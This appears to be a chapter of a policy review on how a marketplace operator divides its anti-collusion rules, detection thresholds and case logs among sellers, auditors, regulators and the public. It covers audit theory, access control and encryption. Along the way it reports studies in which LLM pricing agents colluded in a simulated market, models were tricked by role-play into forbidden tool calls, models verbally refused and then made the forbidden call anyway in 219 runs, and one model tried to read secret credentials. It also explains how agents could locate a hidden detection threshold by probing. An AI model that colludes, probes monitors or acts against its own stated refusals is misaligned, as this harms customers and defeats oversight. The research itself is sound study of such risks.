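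Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, studied the announcement itself with a more elaborate model. A company has trained an AI model on personal data, and some users ask it to delete theirs. The trained model still carries the data's influence even after the company deletes the stored records. Removing that influence is called machine unlearning, and it tends to make the model less accurate, so the company is tempted to do it badly. An auditor decides how many tests to run and fines the company if any test fails.

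Let ε measure how much influence the company leaves behind, and let m be the number of tests. In the simplified version of the model, the probability of detection is

1 − e^(−mε)

Two tests catch a company with ε = 0.5 about 63% of the time and a company with ε = 0.1 about 18% of the time. The auditor values revenue from fines and thorough deletion, but pays for each test. Lin and colleagues compare an auditor who keeps the number of tests (m) secret with one who announces it before the company chooses ε.

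When m is secret, changing it can't influence what the company does, so the auditor picks the number that brings in the most fine revenue after costs. When the auditor announces m, the company responds to it, and the auditor can choose m with that response in mind. Announcing can't leave the auditor worse off, because it could announce the number it would have chosen in secret and get the same response. Lin and colleagues prove that the auditor always does better by announcing.

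Disclosure doesn't always improve compliance. If the auditor puts enough weight on revenue and costs relative to deletion, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret. The company then deletes less thoroughly, but the auditor comes out ahead by its own measure because it saves on tests and collects more in fines. A public authority probably shouldn't use that measure, since fines are a poor substitute for compliance. If the auditor cares enough about deletion, it has no reason to announce fewer tests, and disclosure doesn't weaken compliance.

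Lin and colleagues also ran simulations, calibrated on a small model that recognises handwritten digits. Both the auditor and the company did better with disclosed audits than with secret ones. The reported gain of up to 2,549% for the auditor comes from comparing disclosed audits with a method that ignores how the company will respond, so it doesn't measure the benefit of disclosure.

The theorem can't justify publishing a detection threshold, because the auditor in it announces how much it will inspect. It also assumes that the company believes the announcement and calculates its best response, and that the auditor knows the main characteristics of the company's model. But it would be useful on the marketplace for the probability of detection to rise smoothly as a violation gets worse, as it does in the theorem's setup, because there would then be no threshold to stay just below.

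A marketplace operator could get some of the same effect with random checks. Besides running its automatic detector, it could have staff closely examine prices in randomly chosen weeks, and it could publish the share of weeks checked. Agents that kept their joint rises at 3.9% would still risk a sanction. In the worked case, if these checks raised the probability of a sanction for milder collusion from 0.05 to 0.15, that collusion would no longer be profitable, even with a published threshold. The operator would have to pay for staff who are good at telling collusion from coincidence.

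### What the market experiment tested

The argument so far depends on AI agents responding to penalties. The market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues is evidence that they can. In their simulated market of two firms and two products, each model received prompts with the goal of maximising its firm's long-run profit, along with the firm's costs, up to 30 rounds of market history and its own notes from earlier rounds. The firms could not message each other, but each could see how the market had responded to past decisions.

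The researchers compared three regimes:

- **Ungoverned.** The prompt contained no rules about competition.
- **Constitutional.** The prompt contained a written ban on collusion, on dividing the market and on restricting output to raise prices. It warned that decisions might be monitored, but nobody enforced the ban. (This has nothing to do with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method.)
- **Institutional.** Software enforced the manifest, and each round's prompt included the notice about the firm's standing.

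The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings played 15 runs under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. The researchers chose the manifest's parameters in pilot runs and fixed them before collecting the results.

They graded collusion from tier 0 (no evidence) to tier 4 (severe), based on how far one firm dominated each product and how far each firm specialised in one product. They compared both measures with their levels at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, where each firm, without coordinating, produces the most profitable amount given the other's output. A run was severe if, for example, market concentration was more than 80% above its equilibrium level.

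| Outcome | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institutional regime reduced the mean tier in all six pairings, and the drop is too large and consistent to be plausibly due to chance. The written ban had no reliable effect. It seemed to help the Grok-4 Fast pair, whose mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but the GPT-5 Mini pair's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. These are small 2025 models, well behind today's best, and more capable agents might respond differently to both the ban and the fines.

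The threat of penalties alone didn't produce the improvement. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. Of the 90 institutional runs, 81 had at least one enforcement action, and in those runs the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. Many firms therefore both read about enforcement and experienced it, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

The paper also cannot show that publishing the rules caused the improvement. No regime kept its rules officially secret, but the firms saw only the short notice, which left out the detection thresholds. The examples in the appendices show that the notice also left out the concentration limit for recovery and the full schedule of fines. It did give a firm under review the number of clean rounds it still needed and advice to diversify across products. Once the software had fined a firm, the notice also gave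 the penalty rate, the latest fine and the total paid so far.

From the agents' point of view, the institutional regime looked much like Dan-Cohen's partial separation, with guidance on conduct for the firms and detailed decision rules for the enforcers. The result shows that enforcement can work when the thresholds are withheld from agents. No regime let agents see the thresholds, so it is unknown whether seeing them would have led agents to collude less or more.

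The institutional regime also differed from the constitutional one in several ways at once, adding fines, status reports, advice on recovery and news of the other firm's standing. Any of these might have contributed, and the advice to diversify is close to an instruction to stop dividing the market. A regime with the same notices but no fines would have shown how much of the effect came from the wording alone.

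Another problem with the outcome measure is that the collusion tiers measure the same two things the detector monitored, concentration and specialisation. If the firms had switched to another form of collusion, such as each cutting output of both products equally, the tiers would hardly have changed. Total profit was 16% lower than in the ungoverned runs, which suggests that customers did benefit, but fines may account for part of the fall.

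### Monitoring that the agent doesn't know about

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports a seemingly contrary result: no detectable deterrent effect from runtime enforcement. The study gave six language models simulated tools in areas such as finance and medicine, including tools that could retrieve confidential records. In most runs, a user tried to get the model to make a forbidden tool call, often with a trick such as asking it to play a character who ignores the rules. The full study has 17,420 usable runs.

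Each scenario ran in three modes. In the first, nobody monitored the tool calls. In the second, software logged violations without changing anything the model saw. In the third, software blocked forbidden calls, returned a denial message and removed personal details from tool outputs. Under the standard prompt, silent logging changed the share of runs without a forbidden attempt by at most 2.7 percentage points for any model, and blocking changed it by at most 4.5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Cartagena and Teixeira note that their samples were large enough to reliably detect only effects of about 10 to 13 points or more, so a smaller deterrent effect may exist.

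But the study's design made a deterrent effect very unlikely. A model can't respond to monitoring it can't detect, so the silent mode shows only that logging doesn't disturb the behaviour it records. In the blocking mode, the first sign of enforcement was a denied call. By then the model had already made a forbidden attempt, and any attempt counted as a failure, even a blocked one. A model that stopped after one denial therefore received the same score as one that kept trying. There was also no fine or other lasting penalty. The study is good evidence that secret surveillance doesn't deter by itself, but it provides very little evidence about penalties disclosed to agents in advance.

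Blocking did reduce the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and then revealed personal data in its answer, by 6 to 31 percentage points depending on the model. An operator that can stop a violation before it does harm has less need to deter it, and blocking works even if the agent doesn't know the rule. Collusion is harder to block this way because no single price change is forbidden and the pattern appears only after several changes.

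The same study offers better evidence on telling agents the rules of conduct. When the prompt included instructions to check that an action was authorised and not to access sensitive personal data without permission, all six models made fewer forbidden attempts. The share of runs with no forbidden attempts rose from 80% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2. By contrast, the written ban in the market experiment had no reliable effect. This may be because the market prompt contained an instruction to maximise profit, which obeying the ban would have reduced. That is only a guess, since the studies used different models and tasks, but it fits the view that a published rule needs a penalty mainly when agents gain by breaking it.

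Even with the safety instructions, models refused a request in words but made the forbidden call anyway in 219 runs. An agent's statement that it has read and accepted a rule is therefore weak evidence that it will comply. Knowing about enforcement may also weaken an agent's restraint. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it, reasoned that the tools' own access controls could determine what was allowed, and then tried to read four secret credentials. The software blocked the attempts. One run can't show how common this is, but an operator that tells agents about its safeguards should test for it.

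Researchers could test the effect of publishing detection rules directly by rerunning the simulated market with the same detector and fines, varying only what firms are told about detection. Some firms would see the monitored categories, as before, while others would also see the thresholds. The researchers should measure prices and total output as well as the quantities the detector monitors, in case collusion changes form. If publishing thresholds mostly helps honest agents, there should be fewer fines and no increase in prices. If it mostly helps agents evade enforcement, firms' market shares should bunch just inside the published limits.

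## How can one set of rules be divided among different readers?

An operator that keeps a detection threshold secret from sellers can still tell them what it measures, give a range that contains it, or publish the old number after replacing it. Each option gives honest sellers some guidance while helping dishonest ones less than the exact current threshold would.

### Units of division

The operator can release or withhold a whole document, or go as far as answering one question about one value. Take the marketplace's thresholds, under which three joint price rises of at least 4% within a week open a case. From coarse to fine, the options are:

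| Unit | What a seller could receive | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | All eight fields, or none | One secret number would keep even the ban on collusion secret |
| Section | The rules on sanctions, but nothing on detection | Sellers lose the general description of the signals, which does little harm |
| Field | The signals, but not the thresholds | Someone has to classify every field |
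| Range | A statement that the minimum rise lies between 3% and 6% | A wide range is uninformative, and a narrow one nearly gives the number away |
| Yes-or-no answer | Confirmation that joint rises of 3.5% would not open a case | A series of answers reveals the number |

A range is usually better than a number with random noise added. If the operator added noise and announced a minimum rise of 4.7%, a seller that relied on this figure would get into trouble without knowing why. *ToolMinimize* (2026), which describes a program that rewrites what agents send to outside tools, rejects noise because email addresses and dates must keep a fixed format. The program instead makes fields less specific by degrees.

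The operator can also release a field later. A detector's threshold is sensitive while it is in use, but much less so three months after the operator has replaced it. Sales figures also become less valuable to rivals over time, but a customer's illness stays private for good. The delay shouldn't outlast the reader's need, because a seller with 30 days to appeal can't use evidence that arrives on day 60.

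### From one master version to several views

If the operator wrote a separate rulebook for each reader, someone would eventually update one and forget another, and the auditor would then check a threshold that the detector no longer used. A four-step procedure avoids this.

1. **Keep one master version.** The operator stores all eight fields together and saves every change as a new version. Quessada-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, adapts this practice from software engineering to agent systems. Saved versions never change, and a "baseline" fixes which versions of the prompts, tools, models and policies belong together. On the marketplace, a baseline would tie each threshold to the detector code that used it.
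2. **Classify each field for each reader.** The operator asks what harm the reader could do with the field and what task the reader needs it for. If there is a need and little harm, the reader gets the field. If there is harm and no need, the operator withholds it. If there are both, the operator looks for a smaller unit, a delay or a stricter duty of confidentiality.
3. **Derive every view from the master.** A program should do this, because people make copying errors. Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, reports that one of a company's own programs carried a duplicate of the table that set what it could disclose, and the duplicate drifted away from the original.
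4. **Record what the operator withholds and why.** Each view lists the fields and entries it omits, with the reason and a date for review.

People can easily misjudge what a reader's task requires. For *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine people who work in or alongside EU regulators on manipulative website designs. Researchers had built many tools that detect and label such designs, but the practitioners needed evidence that a design broke a particular legal provision. A competition authority would probably also find a file linking price rises to the ban more useful than a list of detector scores.

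Different views should still refer to the same events. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends separate views for users, developers, auditors and affected people, all tied to one identifier for the action and one source record. If a seller appeals against case 31, the auditor can then find that case in its own view.

The list of omissions lets a reader work out how much they might be missing. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires that an auditor with only some of the records still be able to put bounds on what the system did. Suppose the auditor sees nine cases, two of which ended in a fine, and a note that the operator has withheld three more cases. The total number of fines is then between two and five. Without the note, the auditor would report two. The operator may need to give a seller a vaguer note,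 since learning of a withheld case could alert the seller to an investigation.

Oswal's system withholds any field that nobody has classified. This is a sensible default for privacy, but an operator could hide a new field from the auditor indefinitely by never classifying it. The list of omissions should therefore include unclassified fields.

### The marketplace, field by field

The operator holds the master copy and sees all eight fields. The table below treats a seller and its pricing agent as one reader, because the seller can put anything it knows into the agent's prompt.

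| Field | Sellers | Auditor | Competition authority | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who is governed | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 2. Ban on collusion | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 3. Sanction ladder | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 4. Appeal and restoration | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 5. Detection signals | General description | Exact formulas | Exact formulas | General description |
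| 6. Detection thresholds | Old values, three months after replacement | Current and old values | Current and old values | Old values, three months after replacement |
| 7. Detector code | None | Full, on the operator's machines | Only on formal demand | None |
| 8. Case log | Own cases, without rivals' confidential data | All cases, without customers' names | All cases, with customers' names if it needs witnesses | Yearly totals |

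The sellers' cell for detection signals is a compromise similar to the one EU law makes for search rankings. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers online marketplaces and search engines. According to a summary from the European Parliament, they must describe how payment can influence a ranking, if it can. They need not disclose their algorithms, or information that would with reasonable certainty let someone harm consumers by manipulating search results. A seller charged with collusion has a stronger claim to details than one with a poor ranking, because it has more at stake.

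The sellers' cell for thresholds applies only if the thresholds measure symptoms of collusion and crossing one only opens a case. Otherwise, sellers should see the current values.

A seller's own cases are hard to separate from its rivals' because evidence of a joint price rise includes the rival's prices. The operator can leave those prices in, since they were public. It should remove the rival's costs, stock levels and sales, which the seller couldn't have observed and doesn't need in order to argue that it set its own prices independently.

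Yearly totals are enough for most of the public, but not for a customer who overpaid. That customer needs to know which purchases the case covers, who is responsible and how to claim a refund. Designers seem to neglect this reader. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, mostly research papers. They found clear monitoring records in 37, but a clear way to challenge an action in only one. They note that companies may have procedures they don't publish.

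### Why the tiers don't form a ladder

The marketplace's readers don't fit the graded access levels that organisations often use, where each level includes everything below it. The auditor reads the detector code but not customers' names, while the authority can get the names but doesn't routinely see the code, so neither one's access includes the other's. The three sellers can't be ranked either, because the highest-ranked seller would see the other two's trading data.

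Financial regulation already treats thresholds and code differently. Under the EU's MiFID II directive, an authority may require a firm that trades by algorithm to describe its strategies, trading limits, main risk controls and tests. The list doesn't name source code, although the authority may also ask for further information about the firm's systems.

In 2015, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed requiring certain automated traders to hand over source code without a subpoena. Firms and exchanges objected, and the commissioners voted three to two to drop the plan in *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). The CFTC can still obtain code by subpoena but has no routine access to it, which is roughly the position of the authority in the table.

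Access can also depend on subject instead of rank. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (Xu, 2026) specifies a directory service for AI agents in which each search node may show only agents from the domains it is authorized to cover, so two nodes of equal rank can show different entries. An operator could divide its case log among auditors in the same way, giving one auditor access to cases about household goods and another access to cases about electronics.

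### What the policy engine sees and what the log keeps

Oswal's August 2026 paper applies field-by-field division to single actions. Before an agent acts, it sends a request to a policy engine, a program that checks the request against the rules. The decision then goes into a permanent log. A simple design sends the whole request to the engine and also stores it in the log. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) studies such a system, in which audit records hold the input to each request and the result of every rule. These records are convenient for auditors, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log, which contains personal data and task details, is a high-value target for attackers.

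Oswal argues that neither place needs the whole request. The engine needs only the properties that rules refer to, and the log needs only a commitment to the request. The design sorts the fields of each type of action into three classes. (Oswal calls them tiers, but they group fields, not readers.)

| Class | Which fields belong to it | What the engine receives |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Those a rule may use and that don't identify a person or record | The exact value |
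| Derived | Those a rule may use but that do identify someone or something | A property of the value |
| Payload | Those no rule has a legitimate reason to use | Nothing |

In Oswal's worked example, an agent wants to email Jane.Doe@Customer.COM with the subject "patient 778812 discharge summary". The message has 2,048 bytes and two attachments. The request goes through five steps:

1. Software on the customer's side computes a digest of the full request.
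2. It then reduces the request to three items: the domain customer.com, the size and the number of attachments.
3. It sends these to the engine, along with both the digest of the request and a digest of the classification table it used. The server compares the latter with a digest of its own table.
4. The engine applies the rules to the three items. It can enforce a rule that allows email only to customer.com, but nobody can write a rule about the subject line.
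5. The log records the type of action, the decision, the rule that matched and the two digests.

The address and the subject never enter the permanent log. An auditor who later gets the original request from the customer can recompute the digest and confirm that the request is the same. Because the digest covers the full request, the operator can reclassify a field without invalidating old entries. However, someone who knows the rest of a request could test a short list of likely subject lines against the digest.

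The engine handles other identifying fields in similar ways. For a payment, the data it receives shows whether the payee is on an approved list, but not who the payee is. For a file, it receives the folder but not the file name. An earlier version kept file names and tried to strip out identifying numbers, but "patient-record-778812" passed through unchanged because the filter only matched segments made up entirely of digits. After a test revealed the leak, the developers dropped file names altogether, so an operator can no longer write a rule for one type of file.

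Oswal counted 19 fields across five types of action in the company's own reference rules. Eleven were in the policy class, six were derived and two were payload, so eight fields (42%) never left the customer's side in their original form. Three classes may not be enough elsewhere, since the count covers only one set of rules and the system runs only in a few private pilots. Oswal doesn't report how often outsiders could identify people from the derived properties, and concedes that some reveal a good deal. For example, the name of a specialist medical service may disclose what kind of patient a request concerns.

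The ease with which an administrator can change the classification is also a risk. Moving the subject line from payload to policy would send its text out with every email, and no rule would block this or raise an alarm. Oswal's remedy is to let the customer set a cap on its own side that the central table can't exceed, but the cap is off by default.

### How harmless pieces add up

Even if each view is safe by itself, readers can combine them to learn what was meant to be hidden. Suppose the operator's yearly totals show nine fines among three sellers. One seller knows it paid two, and another knows it paid three. If they share these numbers, they learn that the third seller paid four. The operator could publish a range or pool several years, but the public would then know less about how often it catches collusion.

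*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests how well AI agents prevent someone from combining their answers to infer private information. In one example, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second has records of what each customer bought and the third holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John is checking himself for a heart condition, though he has not been diagnosed with one.

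The researchers used 119 scenarios, with both harmful and legitimate combinations. The questioner was a language model that already had a correct plan for what to ask, so the test measured resistance to a well-prepared attacker. The table gives the share of harmful scenarios in which the attacker learned none of the secret, followed by the share of legitimate ones that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
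|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons about its own data only | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Each agent also estimates what the questioner already knows and wants | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Agents pool their records of past questions, and any one can veto an answer | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

Suspicion alone blocked most attacks but also turned away more legitimate questions. Pooled records blocked nearly as many attacks without that drawback. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better with any of the defences, but the advantage of pooling probably doesn't depend much on the model, because nobody can judge whether one more piece is safe to release without knowing which pieces the reader already has. The marketplace operator could record every disclosure to each reader, but it still wouldn't know what the readers tell one another.

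Information can also leak along a chain of agents even when none of them forwards private data. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses this case. Each agent's output depends on its private data and so carries traces of it, which can accumulate from one agent to the next. An operator that checks only for copied text would miss these traces.

### How outcomes reveal a threshold

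Sellers can also learn a threshold by watching what the operator does. Suppose the detector gives each week's prices a suspicion score between 0.00 and 1.00, in steps of 0.01, and opens a case when the score reaches a secret threshold. There are 101 possible thresholds. Each outcome is a yes-or-no answer, and a well-chosen test rules out about half of the remaining values. Six answers can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 values and seven can distinguish 2⁷ = 128, so seven are enough. If the threshold is 0.70, the search could go like this:

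| Score tried | Case opened? | Thresholds still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | No | 0.51 to 1.00 (50 values) |
| 0.75 | Yes | 0.51 to 0.75 (25 values) |
| 0.63 | No | 0.64 to 0.75 (12 values) |
| 0.69 | No | 0.70 to 0.75 (6 values) |
| 0.72 | Yes | 0.70 to 0.72 (3 values) |
| 0.71 | Yes | 0.70 to 0.71 (2 values) |
| 0.70 | Yes | 0.70 |

Setting the threshold more precisely barely helps the operator. With steps of 0.001 there would be 1,001 possible thresholds, and sellers could find the right one with ten answers. Publishing a range helps sellers only a little. With steps of 0.01, they need five answers instead of seven if they know that the threshold lies between 0.60 and 0.80.

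Real probing would be slower than the search above, which opens four cases and might get a seller suspended. A cautious seller could start at 0.00 and go up by 0.01 each week, which would open only one case but take 71 weeks. Sellers also can't set their scores exactly, and a score for joint price rises depends on what rivals do. That protects the threshold from a lone seller, but sellers that want to collude can probe together.

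Notices can also reveal hidden rules. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated market, firms didn't know the concentration limit for relief, but a firm under review received a count of its clean rounds every round. If that count depended mainly on the limit, the firm could tell each time whether it had met the limit. Six such yes-or-no answers could identify a limit set between 0.50 and 1.00 in steps of 0.01.

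### What it costs to stop probing

The operator can reveal less by reporting once a quarter, rather than weekly, whether a seller has triggered any case. But an honest seller might then repeat an innocent pattern for weeks without knowing that it looks suspicious, and might lose the records that explain its prices before it hears of the problem. The operator can limit this harm by giving vague early warnings and disclosing the full evidence as soon as it brings a charge.

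The operator can also change the threshold. If it drew a new value between 0.60 and 0.80 every week, sellers could infer little from last week's outcome about this week's. But two sellers with the same score could be treated differently just because of the date, and a seller couldn't rely on having been cleared before. Fuller's requirement that rules be fairly stable counts against this, though less strongly if crossing the threshold only opens a case. The operator could promise that a score below 0.60 will never open one. Honest sellers would then know how to avoid a case, but colluding sellers could also stay below 0.60 safely.

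Research on classifiers, the rules that sort people or firms into groups, gives some reason to doubt that secrecy helps the rule-setter. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who try to learn a hidden rule and game it. It defines the "price of opacity" as the extra error the rule-setter makes by hiding a rule designed to withstand gaming, and gives a condition under which hiding the rule does more harm than good.

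*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies rules that change over time. People who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ describes the weighting. At γ = 0.9, that is a factor of ten. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) shows that a rule-setter who chooses rules at random can do better by revealing the choices, because people's responses are then predictable. Both results concern errors in sorting people who each act alone, so they may not apply to sellers that coordinate.

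The operator can't limit what sellers learn from outcomes, since every week of trading is a test, but it can limit direct questions, such as developers' requests to check a new agent against the detector. In the worst case for the attacker, three yes-or-no answers would still leave at least 13 of the 101 thresholds possible. The limit should cover all three sellers together, because they could share the answers. A developer that updates its agent every month would soon run out of questions and might have to release a version without knowing whether its normal behaviour looks like collusion. The auditor could run those checks instead and explain any problem in general terms, though each explanation would reveal a little more about the detector.

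Changing thresholds regularly makes it less risky to disclose the old ones. A seller can use an old threshold to check whether the operator treated it like its rivals, and reopen its case if not. Colluding sellers can also use old thresholds to estimate the next one, so the operator should vary them enough to make those estimates unreliable.

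## How do access control and encryption keep the tiers apart?

Operators usually enforce the tiers by keeping the master copy of the rules on a server that checks who is asking and sends back only the fields that reader may see. Encryption can also enforce the tiers, with less reliance on the server, because a reader without the right key gets only ciphertext.

### Filtering by role and by attribute

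Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to roles such as "seller" or "auditor" and gives each person one or more roles. *LLMAC* (2026) describes this model as simple and easy to scale, but poor at handling changing circumstances, such as the time of a request. On the marketplace, anyone with the auditor role could read every case at any time. The operator could create narrower roles, such as "auditor for case 31 in January", but covering 200 cases over 12 months would require 2,400 roles.

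Attribute-based access control replaces the long list of roles with conditions. As Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it for NIST, the US standards agency, the server checks a policy against attributes of the reader, the record and the requested operation, and sometimes against outside conditions such as the date. The policy for case 31 might let auditors assigned to the case read its records until 31 January, but not change them. It could also require a stated purpose, such as reviewing an appeal. The server can check that this purpose fits the facts, for example that the seller in case 31 has appealed, but not that it is the reader's real reason for wanting the file.

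The server also has to check who is making each request. Alzahrani and Alaskar, in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, found that a compromised agent could read the entire log of a relay that lacked this check. They also found that giving each agent its own credentials and letting only the operator read the log prevented this, and added about a quarter of a millisecond per message.

Even a server that checks every request correctly holds all its data in readable form. In *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption*, Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters (2007) point out that anyone who breaks into the server gets all the data, and that a break-in becomes more likely as companies copy data to more servers. Whoever runs the server doesn't need to break in. An administrator at the marketplace could give a favoured seller the auditor attribute for an hour, then remove both the attribute and the access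 log entry, and an auditor who inspected the settings the next day would find nothing wrong.

### A key for each field

With encryption, the server can store a field without being able to read it. For the marketplace's detection thresholds, the procedure has four steps:

1. A program draws a random key and encrypts the thresholds with it. No other field uses this key.
2. It then encrypts the key itself three times, once each for the operator, the auditor and the competition authority. Each of them has published a public key, which locks, and has kept a private key, which unlocks.
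3. The server stores the encrypted thresholds and the three locked copies of the key in one file, which anyone may download.
4. The auditor unlocks its copy of the key with its private key and uses it to read the thresholds. A seller can download the same file but can't unlock any of the copies.

It might seem simpler to encrypt the whole rule set with one shared key, or to send each reader a separate encrypted document. Marangone, Di Ciccio and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling data confidentiality with public blockchains*, explain what is wrong with both. Everyone with a shared key can read everything, while a sender who makes separate documents can put different information in each. Their example is the export document for a wheelchair ramp. The carrier needs the shipping order, customs needs the invoice too, and only customs needs the statement on labour and environmental standards. Keeping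 the parts in one document makes it harder to alter or replace one of them unnoticed. On the marketplace, the auditor and the authority would likewise open the same encrypted thresholds, so the operator couldn't show them different numbers in that file. (Whether the detector uses those numbers is another matter.)

Encryption protects the thresholds from the company that hosts the server, from thieves, and from the operator's staff in other departments. But it can't hide a field from whoever wrote it, and the operator sets the thresholds, so it can always tell them to a favoured seller. Encryption is more useful for material that the operator didn't write. A seller that wants to show that rising costs explain its prices could encrypt its accounts so that only the auditor and the authority can read them. The operator would then store a file it can't open, and would have to rely on the auditor's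 account of what the file shows.

The number of locked keys grows fast. With 200 cases, five protected parts in each and four readers, there are 4,000, and adding an auditor requires 1,000 more. A computer can produce these quickly, but knowing every reader in advance and keeping the list correct is harder. NIST's *Overview and Considerations of Access Control Based on Attribute Encryption* describes the general problem that, with ordinary public-key encryption, keys have to change whenever the access policy or the readers' attributes do.

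### Locking a file with a policy

Attribute-based encryption lets the operator lock a field for a description of its readers instead of a list of names. In the version that Bethencourt and colleagues introduced, the policy is part of the encrypted file and the attributes are part of each reader's key. A policy for case 31 could be:

REGULATOR or (AUDITOR and CASE-31)

Any regulator can open this file, and so can an auditor assigned to case 31. If a new auditor takes over the case, the issuer gives that auditor a key with both attributes, and the file doesn't have to change. A program would normally encrypt the field with a faster method and use the policy to encrypt the field's key.

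The main difficulty is stopping readers from pooling their attributes. Suppose an auditor is assigned only to case 12, and a seller's lawyer holds the CASE-31 attribute because the seller is a party to that case. Neither may open the file, which requires both AUDITOR and CASE-31, but together they hold both attributes. A server that checks each person separately would refuse them both. Encryption must also keep them out, even if they share everything they have.

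Bethencourt and colleagues solve this by building a different random number into each reader's key. In a simplified version with small numbers, the issuer of the keys has a master secret, 7. The program that encrypts the file draws a random number, 10, and masks the contents with 7 × 10 = 70, so a reader who can compute 70 can remove the mask. The program ties the whole 10 to REGULATOR. It also splits the 10 into 4, which it ties to AUDITOR, and 6, which it ties to CASE-31. A reader whose personal number is r can compute (7 + r) × 10 from the general part of the key, and r times the relevant share from each attribute. Subtracting the attribute results from (7 + r) × 10 should leave 70.

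| Who tries | General part | Attribute parts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator, r = 4 | (7 + 4) × 10 = 110 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 70, so the file opens |
| The auditor on case 31, r = 2 | (7 + 2) × 10 = 90 | 2 × 4 + 2 × 6 = 20 | 70, so the file opens |
| The auditor on case 12, r = 3, with the lawyer, r = 5 | (7 + 3) × 10 = 100 | 3 × 4 + 5 × 6 = 42 | 58, so it stays shut |

Using the lawyer's general part instead gives 120 − 42 = 78, which is also wrong. With numbers this small, the two could work out the answer by algebra. The real scheme puts the numbers in the exponents of elements of a mathematical group, where readers can combine them in certain ways but can't find out what they are.

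The policy is usually attached to the file in readable form, which can reveal more than intended. For example, a seller who sees that a file in the log is open only to regulators may guess that an investigation is under way. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, a 2025 survey, describes a proposal for networks of language models that hides the policy and allows access to be withdrawn.

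### Who hands out the attributes

A single issuer of attributes could create a key for itself with all of them, giving it the same power as the administrator of a filtering server. Lewko and Waters's *Decentralizing Attribute-Based Encryption* therefore lets any number of independent authorities issue attributes. Once someone has set up a few common parameters, each authority publishes its own public key and doesn't need to know about the others. On the marketplace, the competition authority could certify auditors while an independent appeals panel assigned them to cases.

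Independent authorities can't agree on a random number for each reader, so Lewko and Waters derive a value from the reader's global identifier, such as an official registration number. A reader can combine attributes from different authorities only if the authorities issued them for the same identifier. Each identifier must therefore belong to one person, because staff at an audit firm who shared one could pool their attributes.

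A dishonest authority can give away its own attributes but not anyone else's. If a corrupt appeals panel gave CASE-31 to anyone who asked, the recipients would still need AUDITOR to open the file. The other half of the sample policy lacks this protection because REGULATOR is enough on its own, so whoever issues that attribute can open every file with this policy. The operator could require two attributes from separate issuers there too, such as REGULATOR and a court's approval of the investigation, but the regulator would then have to wait for the court.

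### Keys in three parts

Some files may be too sensitive for any one party to open alone, such as a report of collusion that names its source, an employee of one of the sellers. A threshold key can protect such a file by requiring a minimum number of parties to open it together. Under a two-of-three rule, the operator, the auditor and the regulator each hold one share of the key, and any two shares open the file.

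The standard method uses a straight line. Let the key be 20, and let a program draw a random slope, say 5. The line is then

y = 20 + 5x

The operator gets the value 25 at x = 1, the auditor gets 30 at x = 2, and the regulator gets 35 at x = 3. Any two of them can use their points to work out the line, which gives the key at x = 0. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line can be drawn from a single point to any possible key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Better systems also have the holders create their shares jointly and each do part of the decryption, so that the complete key never exists on one machine.

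It can be unwise to require every share of a key for decryption, because losing one share makes the data unreadable. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul its online election because one of three trustees lost his part of the key and all three parts were needed to decrypt the result, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts. The rule was meant to prevent two trustees from colluding. In the view of heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers evidently thought collusion a much bigger risk than locking themselves out. For the rerun they adopted a two-of-three rule and clearer written procedures, according to Graham Turner of the news site Digit.

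If each holder has a 2% chance of losing a share in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing the file is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, when all three shares are needed, and about 0.12% when any two are enough. But the two-share rule also lets any two holders open the file without the third. On the marketplace, the operator and the auditor are probably the most likely pair to do this, since the operator may well pay the auditor's fees. Requiring the regulator's share plus one other would prevent that, but the file would then be lost if the regulator lost its share.

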